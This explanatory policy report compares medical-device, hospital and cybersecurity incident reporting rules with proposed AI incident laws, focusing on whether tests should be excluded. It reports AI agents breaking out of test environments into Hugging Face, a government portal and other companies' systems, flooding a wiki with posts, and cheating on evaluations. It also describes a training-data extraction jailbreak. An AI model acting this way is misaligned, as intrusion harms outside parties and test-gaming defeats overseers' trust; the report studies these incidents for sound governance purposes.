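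On 11 March 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began merging its adverse event databases into the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which publishes new reports in near real time. The older drug database was updated only quarterly. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) warns companies that easier searching may lead to more lawsuits and more misreadings of the data. Device reports were due to join by the end of May, but in August The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) still used MAUDE, the separate public database for devices.

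The FDA warns that these databases contain duplicate, incomplete and unverified reports, and that a report doesn't show that the drug caused the problem. The reports also can't show how often a reaction happens. A drug with 500 reports of a rash may be safer than one with 50 if far more people take it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI incident databases have the same gap, because they seldom record how widely people use each system.

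Late reports are another weakness. Device manufacturers normally have 30 days to report, or 5 working days for certain high-risk events. Alexander Everhart of Washington University and colleagues studied about 4.4 million device reports from September 2019 to December 2022. According to MedTech Dive, 71% were sent on time, while 9.1% were sent more than 180 days after the manufacturer learned of the event. Another 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports.

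According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, 22.4% of reports on the highest-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk devices, among reports with usable dates. The study could not establish why manufacturers were late or whether the delays had hurt anyone. Because a few companies were responsible for most of the late reporting, the researchers thought stronger enforcement could help.

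### Alternative summary reporting

For almost twenty years, the FDA kept millions of device reports out of MAUDE. *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, from KFF Health News (then Kaiser Health News), revealed the practice in 2019.

The practice began as a way to deal with too many reports. After scandals over unreported device problems led to criminal penalties for companies, the FDA received thousands of reports each month and had about 15 staff to review them. Larry Kessler, then an official at the agency, recalled that many were so alike that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing". He proposed letting manufacturers apply for an exemption from reporting each malfunction or injury publicly. An exempt company would instead send the FDA a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year, and reviewers would look for new problems and sudden increases.

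When the programme started in 2000, it covered only a few devices, and the FDA published the list. The agency later stopped publishing it, and the programme grew to cover about 100 devices. In 2017, companies used it to report more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions. Robert Califf, who led the FDA from 2016 to 2017, said he had never heard of the programme.

Doctors missed many reports about surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue. A patient can bleed to death if a stapler fails on a major blood vessel. Douglas Kwazneski was helping to remove an appendix when the stapler locked up. He searched MAUDE and found nothing, but more than two-thirds of the leading surgeons he surveyed had seen a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016 MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while companies sent nearly 10,000 malfunction reports through the hidden programme.

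The FDA defended the programme as a way to handle "well-known and well-documented" problems. Its reasoning resembled the drug-trial rule that expected reactions need only be reported in a periodic summary. But trial doctors can look up known reactions in the brochure, whereas surgeons who searched MAUDE would have thought that staplers rarely failed. They could have prepared for the failures if they had known what the FDA knew. A former manager at a device company said that sales staff could also show doctors a printout of only the public reports.

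Another of the agency's exemptions let makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports organs, attach a spreadsheet of up to 1,175 injuries alleged in lawsuits to a single public report, so a person counting reports would have counted them as one injury.

After the investigation, researchers called for the FDA to release the data. Commissioner Scott Gottlieb at first said he had no immediate plans to do so, according to KFF Health News' *Device-Safety Experts To FDA*. The agency had already revoked most of the exemptions in 2017. In June 2019 it formally closed the programme and released two decades of reports, according to Citeline's *FDA Ends Summary Reporting Program, Releases 20 Years Of Adverse Events*.

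The FDA's released database of hidden device reports covered 5.7 million incidents, including 2.4 million with blood glucose meters, 2.1 million with dental implants and more than 66,000 with surgical staplers, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA’s Hidden Device Database*. Manufacturers were supposed to report almost all deaths publicly, yet the hidden reports included 176 deaths. About two-thirds fell under an exception for certain heart valves, but the other 59 should have been reported publicly, and companies appeared to have corrected only eight of those in later reports. In 2021 the FDA moved surgical staplers into a class with closer oversight.

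Summary reporting continued after 2019 under a successor programme, which allowed summaries of malfunctions for more than 5,600 types of device, or 87% of all types. These summaries are public, but patient advocates complained that one covering 156 events would still look like a single report. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, November 2026) describes a study in the medical journal *The BMJ*, which found that the FDA had also continued summary reporting through exemptions it never published. In 11% of the summary reports, the manufacturer had wrongly stated that the report described only one event, which left nearly 12,000 events uncounted.

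### Confidential and compulsory reports of hospital errors

Medicine has separate channels for learning from hospital errors and for holding hospitals accountable for the most serious ones. The Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, recommended this division in its 1999 report *To Err Is Human*. It wanted hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries to their state, and to report lesser errors voluntarily and in confidence.

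Congress created the confidential channel in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of an error or near miss to a patient safety organisation, which collects cases from many hospitals, looks for patterns and advises its members. With narrow exceptions, a patient's lawyer cannot obtain that analysis, and a disciplinary board cannot use it against a doctor. These restrictions are much stronger than the one in the drug trial rule, but they don't cover the patient's medical record, and a hospital cannot avoid making a compulsory report by sending the same facts to a patient safety organisation.

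About half of US states require hospitals to report serious errors, such as operating on the wrong part of the body. In Minnesota, a hospital must tell the state if surgeons leave an instrument inside a patient, and the state publishes the number of such events at each hospital. If a nurse notices that an instrument is missing before the surgeon closes the wound, the hospital can analyse the near miss confidentially.

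The two channels let hospitals discuss mistakes frankly without keeping the worst outcomes secret, but hospitals report few harmful events through the compulsory one. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general estimated that hospitals had reported only about 1% of the harmful events it studied to state systems. Most of the events did not meet the states' definitions of a reportable event. Hospitals failed to report many of the others because their internal systems had not identified them, much as AI developers were slow to notice several of the 2026 incidents.

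### A two-tier proposal for AI

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a similar division in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025). They compared 11 American reporting systems in health, transport and digital security, and reviewed 21 studies of how such systems perform. They recommend that AI developers at first report only a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, security breaches and "emergent malicious behavior". Users and companies that build on the models could report less serious harm voluntarily. Officials would review the list regularly and lengthen it as they gained experience.

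They would also use existing systems where possible, so reports of a faulty AI medical device would go to the FDA. They worry that broad or vague criteria would bring officials too many trivial reports, and experience with drug trials supports this concern. Limited resources are another reason to start small. Running the FDA's databases cost almost four times as much each year as the US AI Safety Institute's entire 2024 budget, which Gailmard and colleagues put at $10 million.

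Requiring reports of only a short list of severe events also has a drawback, because early warnings often look minor. Most stapler malfunctions injured nobody, but together they showed that the device could fail at a dangerous moment. Voluntary reports might capture such warnings for products with thousands of users, but they are less likely to do so for an unreleased AI model.

Gailmard and colleagues designed their system for harm that appears after release, and they expect testing to deal with foreseeable risks beforehand. Their system would therefore be a poor fit for incidents during tests, such as the Hugging Face break-in. The drug trial rule is a closer precedent because it applies from the first human trial, often years before the drug goes on sale, and still applies if the company abandons the drug before selling it.

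## How cybersecurity separates authorised tests from incidents

Companies regularly hire specialists to try to break into their computers using the methods a criminal would use, and then repair the weaknesses found. Incident reporting laws generally exclude these penetration tests if the owner of the computers agreed to them, since it is the lack of agreement that makes a break-in an intrusion. An authorised test can therefore crash a system or expose private files without becoming a reportable incident.

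### The exclusion in CIRCIA

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which the US Congress passed in 2022, will require many companies in sectors such as energy, health care and information technology to report serious incidents to CISA, the federal cyber defence agency. The Act excludes any incident "perpetrated in good faith" by someone acting "in response to a specific request by the owner or operator" of the system.

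In its proposed rule of April 2024, CISA explained how it would apply the exclusion. A client would not have to report an outage caused by a contractor who misconfigured a device while working within the terms of a contract. Nor would it have to report a real incident that an authorised penetration test accidentally caused.

The exclusion can also cover independent researchers. Some companies run bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay people who find flaws, or publish policies that tell researchers what they may test. In CISA's view, the exclusion applies to this research if the company gave permission beforehand, so approving an intrusion afterwards would not remove the duty to report it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Proposes Sweeping Cyber Incident Reporting for U.S. Companies* described it as uncertain whether published policies would qualify. CISA's explanation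 indicates that they can, but the proposed definition repeats the statute's phrase "specific request", and a policy addressed to everyone may not count as one.

A company that acts in good faith on its own system may still have to report an incident. For example, if it shuts down part of its network to stop criminals from encrypting it, the shutdown may do most of the damage. The company would still have to report, because the shutdown would not have happened without the attack.

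Security staff may also find an intruder without knowing that a colleague has hired a tester. Under the proposed rule, a company that does not know the cause must report if the damage is serious enough and it reasonably believes that someone may have acted without lawful authority. It has 72 hours to report, which should usually be enough time to ask the colleague. Once the company confirms that the intruder was an authorised tester, it does not have to report.

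CIRCIA also leaves out many real attacks. The proposed rule covers only incidents that have caused a substantial loss of security, a serious effect on safety, a disruption of business, or unauthorised access through a supplier. It does not cover a phishing email that a filter blocks or malware that antivirus software quarantines before it runs. CIRCIA therefore excludes near misses, as the harm-based triggers in the state AI laws do, but its threshold is far lower because nobody has to be hurt. CISA suggests that even brief access to powerful login credentials could be a substantial loss. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably meet that standard if the rule covered the victim company.

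### When a tester strays into someone else's network

Suppose a hospital hires someone to test its patient records system. The tester gets in and accidentally takes the system offline for a day. This seriously disrupts patients and staff, but the exclusion applies because the hospital asked for the test and the tester stayed within the scope of that request.

During the same job, the tester finds a password that also opens a server at the hospital's billing company. The tester uses it and copies some files to show how far an attacker could get. The tester's motive and methods haven't changed, but the billing company never asked anyone to break in, and the hospital could not have consented on its behalf. The exclusion therefore does not apply to this break-in, and the tester may have committed a crime.

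It can be hard to tell who is entitled to authorise a test. In September 2019, Iowa's state court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test courthouses. Two Coalfire employees entered the Dallas County courthouse at night, and the sheriff had them arrested even though they carried a letter of authorisation from state officials. The county, which owned the building, disputed the state's right to authorise a break-in there. Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2020.

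The case is harder when the tester stays inside the client's network but goes beyond what the client allowed. For example, the hospital might tell the tester not to touch its infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients, and the tester might disable several anyway. The hospital would probably have to report the disruption. CISA's discussion of the exclusion does not directly address tests that exceed their authorisation, but the contractor in its example was "acting within the parameters of a contract", and the penetration test was "properly authorized". The statute's exclusion also requires a specific request, and nobody requested an attack on the pumps.

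CISA also cites its own model policy for researchers, which lets them exploit a flaw only as far as necessary to confirm that it exists. They must not use it to copy out data or move into other systems. CISA expects good-faith research to rarely cause a reportable incident, because researchers should stop once they have confirmed the flaw.

One example in CISA's proposed rule complicates the principle of consent. If a cloud company authorised a test of its own systems that accidentally cut off a service its customers depend on, neither the company nor the customers would have to report it, even though the customers did not request the test. An AI developer might cite this example after an agent left its test environment and attacked an outside party, since the developer had authorised the test on its own computers. The comparison is weak because the cloud customers lost a service when the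 provider's system failed, but nobody broke into their own systems.

CIRCIA also differs from the AI laws in who must report. The duty falls on the organisation that experiences the incident, so the billing company, not the tester, would have to report the tester's intrusion if the company was covered and the damage was serious enough. The state AI laws put the duty on the developer, whose model may have caused the harm. A victim usually knows what it lost but may not know who attacked it or why. When Hugging Face announced its break-in, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not that the agent came from an OpenAI test.

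Google's Gemini was in much the same position as the tester who strays outside the authorised systems when it mistook three companies' systems for its practice target. The mistake might count as good faith, if the term can apply to a model, but the companies had not requested a test, so the exclusion would not have applied to them.

### How weaknesses reach the people who can fix them

Security researchers can also report what they find through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, so leaving tests out of incident reports loses less information than it otherwise would. A person who finds a flaw in a product tells its maker privately and explains how to reproduce it. The maker confirms the flaw and prepares a fix, and then one or both of them publish the details so that users know to install the fix. If several makers share the flawed code, a coordinator can help them release their fixes together.

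The finder normally sets a deadline for publication, because the maker might otherwise leave the flaw unrepaired indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to issue a fix. If they meet the deadline, it normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, to give users time to install the fix. The CERT Coordination Center, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that handles many such reports, normally publishes after 45 days. Attackers can learn from the details too, so any deadline is a compromise between pressing the maker to act and protecting people who still use the flawed version.

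OpenAI used this second channel to tell JFrog about the flaw in JFrog's software. It also reported the Medicare breach much as if it were a software flaw, although vulnerability reports are not designed to tell a system's owner that a break-in has already happened. Reporting it this way helped to delay the government's response.

### Disclosure of flaws in AI models

Researchers have already used coordinated disclosure for AI. In 2023 a team that included researchers from Google DeepMind found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever eventually made it print text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published the method on 28 November, 90 days later.

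*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that this kind of reporting is far less developed for AI than for software security. Many AI flaws, such as a model giving dangerous medical advice, are not security holes in the usual sense, so a bug bounty limited to security would not cover them. Developers' terms of service can also forbid the probing that reveals flaws, so researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, so telling a single developer leaves the other models exposed.

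They propose three changes. The first is a standard report form and rules on how researchers should behave while testing. Researchers would use the form to identify the version of the system, describe the flaw and explain how to reproduce it. Instructions for reproducing a flaw are especially useful for AI because a model may respond differently to the same request each time. The second is for developers to accept reports about a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. The third is shared infrastructure to pass each report to every developer and other organisation affected by the flaw.

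The third proposal would help in cases like Irregular's tests, where the same weaknesses affected several developers. The other two would do less for tests that a developer runs itself. Coordinated disclosure works partly because the finder is separate from the maker and can publish if the maker does nothing. When a developer finds a dangerous tendency in its own unreleased model, it is both finder and maker, so no outsider can set a deadline.

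It is also harder to know when an AI flaw has been fixed. A software maker can often correct the faulty code and check that the attack no longer works, but a developer that trains a model to refuse a harmful request may find that the same request still succeeds when reworded. Publishing the details after 90 days could help attackers more than users, who can't repair the model themselves.

### CISA and the long wait for CIRCIA

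CIRCIA's main duty will require covered organisations to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, though others can do so voluntarily.

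Much of the delay is about scope. The proposed rule covers organisations in 16 sectors that are too large to count as small businesses, plus some smaller ones that meet sector-specific criteria. At CISA's public meetings in June, several participants warned that the agency would receive too many reports of little value, according to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026). The FDA has received too many such reports from drug trials for years. CISA asked for more precise wording but did not commit to narrowing the rule. In October, the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* noted that the text under review was not public, so it was unclear how much CISA had changed.

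Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, treats this delay as a warning for AI. Four years after CIRCIA passed, the government had not settled what a company must report, and the term "critical safety incident" could be just as hard to settle. The comparison is fair for federal law, where the FRONTIER Act leaves "loss of control" undefined. The three state laws avoided a similar wait by putting the definition in the statute, but they require reports of very few events.

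CIRCIA gives companies that report more protection than the state AI laws do. Federal, state and local governments may not regulate or punish a company using information they obtained solely through its report. This restriction does not apply to an agency that lets companies meet its reporting rules by filing with CISA. The report is exempt from public records requests, and Fein and colleagues note that filing it does not waive legal privilege. People suing the company cannot use the report as evidence.

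These protections cover the report, not the incident itself. A regulator that learns about the same breach from a customer or a newspaper can still investigate, and customers can still sue using other evidence. If a company fails to report, CISA can ask it for the information and then issue a subpoena. CISA can share subpoenaed information with prosecutors or regulators, so a company that stays silent loses much of the protection it would have had by reporting.

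CISA must pass each report to other appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours of receiving it, and must brief congressional leaders monthly on trends. It can share what it has learned to warn other companies and the public, but must keep the victim anonymous, according to the text on GovInfo. The law will cover thousands of organisations, so removing the name should usually hide the victim, as it does for pilots who report to NASA.

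On 12 November the White House's AI task force discussed ways for banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*. An older law that shields companies when they share threat information with one another and the government was due to expire in December.

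### Investors and European authorities

In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that gives companies listed in the United States four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident. The period starts when the company decides that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. The Attorney General can postpone disclosure if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

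The SEC defines an incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" on a company's systems or conducted through them. A penetration test that the company ordered is authorised, so the definition leaves it out without a separate exclusion. But if an AI agent used a listed developer's computers to attack a stranger, the attack could count as an incident because it was conducted through the developer's systems. The developer would have to disclose the attack only if it was material, and even a serious break-in may be too small to affect a very large company's finances.

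The EU's NIS2 directive covers important organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services. An organisation must send its national authority or emergency response team an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month after that. An incident can be significant if it is capable of causing severe disruption or considerable damage, even if it has not yet done so, whereas CIRCIA's duty applies only after actual harm. NIS2 also allows organisations to report near misses voluntarily.

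Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe incidents affecting the products' security. The deadlines are again 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller notification. The final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available. Manufacturers file through a single platform that sends the report to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

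The owner's permission matters in this law too. A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that "a malicious actor" used it in a system without the owner's permission. A manufacturer does not have to report a flaw found by a hired tester, but should still fix it. The phrase "malicious actor" may be hard to apply to AI agents. The agents that exploited JFrog's software were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI did not intend the attack on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether a court would call the agents or OpenAI malicious. The reporting duty had not begun in July, so JFrog did not have to resolve the question.

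### One breach, several reports

These duties overlap. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* says that a single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. A company that operates in both the United States and Europe may have to file even more reports.

A hypothetical software company is listed in New York and runs a cloud service in the EU. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, it discovers that criminals have exploited a flaw in its own product, stolen customer data and shut down the service. On Wednesday it decides that the breach is material to investors. The table assumes that CIRCIA's final rule is in force with the proposed deadlines and that the company meets the definitions in all four laws.

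| Law | Who is told | What starts the clock | First report due | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | National authority or response team | Awareness of a significant incident | Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Fuller notice by Thursday, 9 a.m.; final report a month later |
| Cyber Resilience Act | National response team and ENISA | Awareness that attackers are exploiting the flaw | Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Fuller notice by Thursday, 9 a.m.; final report within 14 days after a fix |
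| CIRCIA | CISA | Reasonable belief that a covered incident occurred | Thursday, 9 a.m. | Updates when substantial new information appears |
| SEC rule | Investors and the public | Decision that the incident is material | The following Tuesday | An amendment if required details were missing |

By the following Tuesday the company would have sent six documents, while its staff were still trying to restore the service. Some of the duplication is hard to avoid because the recipients need different things. CISA wants technical details to warn other targets, whereas investors want to know what the breach may cost. The company may also be reluctant to publish a weakness for investors before fixing it.

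CIRCIA allows a company to skip the report to CISA if it must send substantially similar information to another federal agency within a similar timeframe. This exception applies only if the two agencies have an agreement to share reports, and the proposed rule identified no existing duty that would qualify. In September the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule around existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The European Commission proposed in November 2025 that companies report under several EU laws, including NIS2, through one entry point. This would save companies from filing the same facts repeatedly, but it would not by itself make the laws' definitions or deadlines match.

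### The Cyber Safety Review Board

None of these reports guarantees an independent investigation of the cause. For three years the United States had a body for such investigations, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Joe Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022, partly on the model of the NTSB. Its members were senior federal officials and security experts from private companies.

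Its best-known report, published in April 2024, covered a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service. Hackers linked to China had obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key created in 2016, which let them forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. They read email from 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

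The board concluded that the intrusion had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also exposed a mistake in Microsoft's public account. In September 2023 Microsoft had said that the hackers probably got the key from a file saved after a software crash. It later told the board that it had found no evidence that such a file contained the key, but it did not correct its public statement until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Under a reporting law that required only the company's first explanation, with no follow-up questions, the error would have remained.

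The board did this without the power to subpoena documents or witnesses. Microsoft cooperated, but a company with more to hide could have refused. The board also had no permanent investigators, unlike the NTSB, and some of its members worked for competitors of the companies under review. Biden had ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers had reached US agencies through a software update, but it first examined a flaw in other software and never reported on SolarWinds. In 2023 the department asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it a limited subpoena power, but Congress did not do so.

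The board therefore depended on whoever ran the department. On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Donald Trump's second term, the department's acting head dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board's. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American telephone companies, and it never published its findings.

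## Whether excluding tests hollows out the duty

A testing exclusion matters most in a law with otherwise broad reporting triggers. In the three state laws, it limits only the deception trigger, and most of the 2026 incidents would have fallen outside those laws anyway. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends much wider triggers, with compulsory reports of near misses and of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Most of the incidents made public in 2026 happened in those settings. If lawmakers added near misses but exempted everything that happens in a test, the exemption would cancel much of the change.

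Most arguments for an exclusion come from people who want reporting duties in general to stay narrow. Their reasoning applies to tests, though much of it is not specifically about California's clause.

### Too many reports

Red-teaming is supposed to make a model fail, and each failure shows that the team is doing its job. If the developer had to report every such failure, officials would spend their time reading about problems the developer had provoked and was already fixing.

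The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) makes this argument more generally, warning that overly broad definitions could produce so many reports that officials miss the serious ones. The Forum would leave near misses and other early warnings to voluntary channels. It is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

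Requiring companies to report incidents in tests would probably produce a large number of reports. A few months before the Hugging Face break-in, METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, as Arnold and Llerena mention. One model that was supposed to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead. Sidhu and colleagues write that automated monitors can already produce enough alerts to burden the staff who check them. Drug companies have had detailed reporting rules for years, yet an FDA audit found only 14% of their expedited reports informative.

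These facts support an exemption for routine results, not for all tests. A red team learns very little when it gets a model to give weapons advice for the fifth time, but if the model emails a stranger during the same exercise, the team has found something it was not looking for. Under the drug trial rule, a reaction counts as surprising if the sponsor had not listed it beforehand, and an AI law could use a similar criterion.

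Routine failures can also be informative in aggregate. If a model cheats in 2% of its tests in March and 9% in June, an official can see the increase without reading any incident reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, which would also avoid punishing a company for finding problems. In July KQED pointed out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models had escaped at companies that did not disclose it, and even a rough count would have helped.

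Voluntary sharing is a weak substitute for mandatory reporting. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities with each other, and the Forum says this has improved security. In May 2026 it was still exploring what to share with governments. It also worries that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. A law can avoid this by tying the duty to the event, so that a company must make the same report whether or not it tells its competitors.

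### Less testing

A company cannot report a danger it never discovered, so a duty to report could make it less willing to look for dangers. Economists have studied this effect in ordinary products. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, concluded that a seller would test and disclose the results unless the law made disclosure compulsory. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, worked out when the effect could make compulsory disclosure worse for society than voluntary disclosure.

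In their model, a firm can pay to find out how much harm its product causes, and buyers pay less for a product they think is dangerous. In an example with invented numbers, a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the firm earns 10 if buyers know it is safe and 2 if they know it is dangerous.

- If the firm must disclose what it knows, buyers assume that a silent firm has not tested. They expect average danger, and the firm earns 5. A firm that tests earns either 10 or 2, which averages 6. Testing gains the firm 1, so it will test only if the test costs less than 1.
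- If the firm may stay silent, buyers suspect that silence hides bad news, and a silent firm earns only 4. A firm that tests earns 10 when the news is good, and stays silent and earns 4 when it is bad, which averages 7. Testing gains the firm 3, so it will pay up to three times as much for a test.

Either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure gives buyers the bad news that firms would otherwise hide, but firms test more when disclosure is voluntary, which leads to more good news.

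The model fits frontier AI only loosely. Firms in the model avoid testing because buyers will learn the results, whereas reports to California's emergency office are confidential. Voluntary disclosure can be the better rule in the model because it produces more favorable results, but a government watching for dangerous AI systems mostly needs the unfavorable ones. Polinsky and Shavell also say that compulsory disclosure would be better if the government could perfectly regulate how firms test, though they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. If firms are strictly liable, meaning that they pay for any harm however careful they were, the two rules have the same effect.

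Other work in this field gives compulsory disclosure qualified support. In *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) describe Shavell's earlier result that compulsory disclosure gives the best outcome when seller and buyer know equally little before the seller investigates. They show that this result no longer holds when the seller already knows more than the buyer. An AI developer usually does know more about its model than the government does.

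Developers have strong reasons of their own to run most capability tests, because without them a company can't tell whether its training worked. A duty to report test findings is more likely to discourage optional work. A developer could cancel a week of open-ended red-teaming, or stop searching old test records, and nobody outside would notice. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing past runs, and a company that feared the consequences could choose not to review its own.

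If a company has to report only what it finds in a risk assessment, and the law does not say how thorough the assessment must be, the company has an incentive to skip the assessment or do it badly. Arnold and Llerena would address this by setting minimum requirements for testing. California leaves most of these decisions to developers. According to Ziosi and colleagues, SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and gives government bodies a role in checking their claims.

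In August 2026, OpenAI asked for part of this solution. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its request that the state require developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security. Under that requirement, developers could not avoid reporting such conduct by choosing not to look for it.

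Monitoring is expensive, however. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. In the same article, Darren Kimura, the head of the AI control company AI Squared, said OpenAI's proposals could become a regulatory "moat" against smaller rivals, though he thought the protections might also be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Governor Newsom that young companies often cannot absorb such costs. The cost is a reason to limit monitoring duties to companies that can afford them, but it is a weaker objection to reporting, because a company that has already noticed an escape can describe it in a page.

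### Dangerous details

A report on a dangerous capability could help someone misuse it. If an evaluator found that a model can guide a beginner through the hardest step in making a toxin, the full test record would contain the instructions, and every office that stored a copy would be another place it could be stolen from.

An official can learn that the model has this ability without receiving the instructions. A first notice could give the date, the model, the type of capability and whether anyone outside the company can use the model. If the official needed to see more, the developer could show the record on its own premises. Frontier Model Forum members already exchange information about capabilities related to chemical, biological and nuclear threats, under an agreement that limits what recipients may do with it. Arnold and Llerena accept that information hazards are a real concern,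 but they also value public scrutiny of safety events.

A report of a model's escape may describe an unrepaired software flaw, and that description needs protection. This justifies limiting what the report contains and who can read it, but it is a poor reason to exempt escapes from reporting, because the urgent facts are whose system the model entered and whether it is still there. The developer can leave the technical details of the flaw out of the first notice and send them to the software's maker.

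### Results that developers already publish

Developers publish many test results in system cards and explain in their safety frameworks how they assess catastrophic risk, so a separate report on the same results could waste time. But a system card normally appears when a developer releases a model, and OpenAI never meant to release the research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. A victim also needs to hear about a break-in well before the next product launch.

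OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows how uneven voluntary disclosure can be. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the company's account of an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During "limited, monitored internal use", staff saw unwanted behaviour that existing evaluations had not caught. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access. It apparently had no legal duty to publish any of this.

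On the other hand, OpenAI did not publicly disclose that its agents had written to outside websites, including a German wiki for software developers. Outside researchers exposed this in September, when they found roughly 17,000 posts on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the omission the next day and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. Both episodes involved an AI system doing something its developer did not want, but the public learned of this one months late because OpenAI alone decided whether to disclose it.

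### Models that run inside the company first

The main argument against a broad exclusion for tests is that it would hide the most capable models during the period when governments know least about them. Developers are usually the first to use their own models, and evaluations take up much of that early period. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to grow as companies use AI to speed up their own research.

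A developer could argue that an unreleased model cannot hurt the public, and that developers need freedom to find and fix faults before release. That argument is weaker now that an OpenAI agent has entered a government portal and about 700 others have joined the attack on Hugging Face. A developer could also point to the regular summaries of internal-use risk that California already requires. But those may arrive up to three months later, and they describe how the company assesses its risks, not what a particular agent did.

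Under the state laws, the developer also decides, at least at first, what a test was "designed to elicit". Outsiders could check that decision if they could see the test plans. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the FRONTIER Act, says the bill would require each very large developer to hire a licensed independent organisation, with access to the developer's operations and records, to assess its safety practices every six months. The organisation could compare the test plans with the events the developer chose not to report. The requirement would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years, so smaller frontier developers would still make the decision alone.

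### Waiting for harm, or for an investigation

Arnold and Llerena argue that a government learns little from a report of mass deaths or enormous damage. That is mostly right, but a government can know about harm without knowing what caused it. If a hospital's computers failed and a patient died, officials might look for criminals until a developer admitted that its own agent was responsible. GovAI's brief recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer, which would help here. Harm is also a clear trigger for reporting, since people rarely disagree about whether someone has died. Its main weakness as a trigger is that the report comes too late to prevent the harm.

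The deception trigger applies earlier, but a developer may need a long investigation to find out whether an incident meets it. METR published its findings on the Hugging Face break-in more than a month after OpenAI's public statement, and its evidence of deception was still mixed. This is why Arnold and Llerena object to making a company answer such questions before it owes a report.

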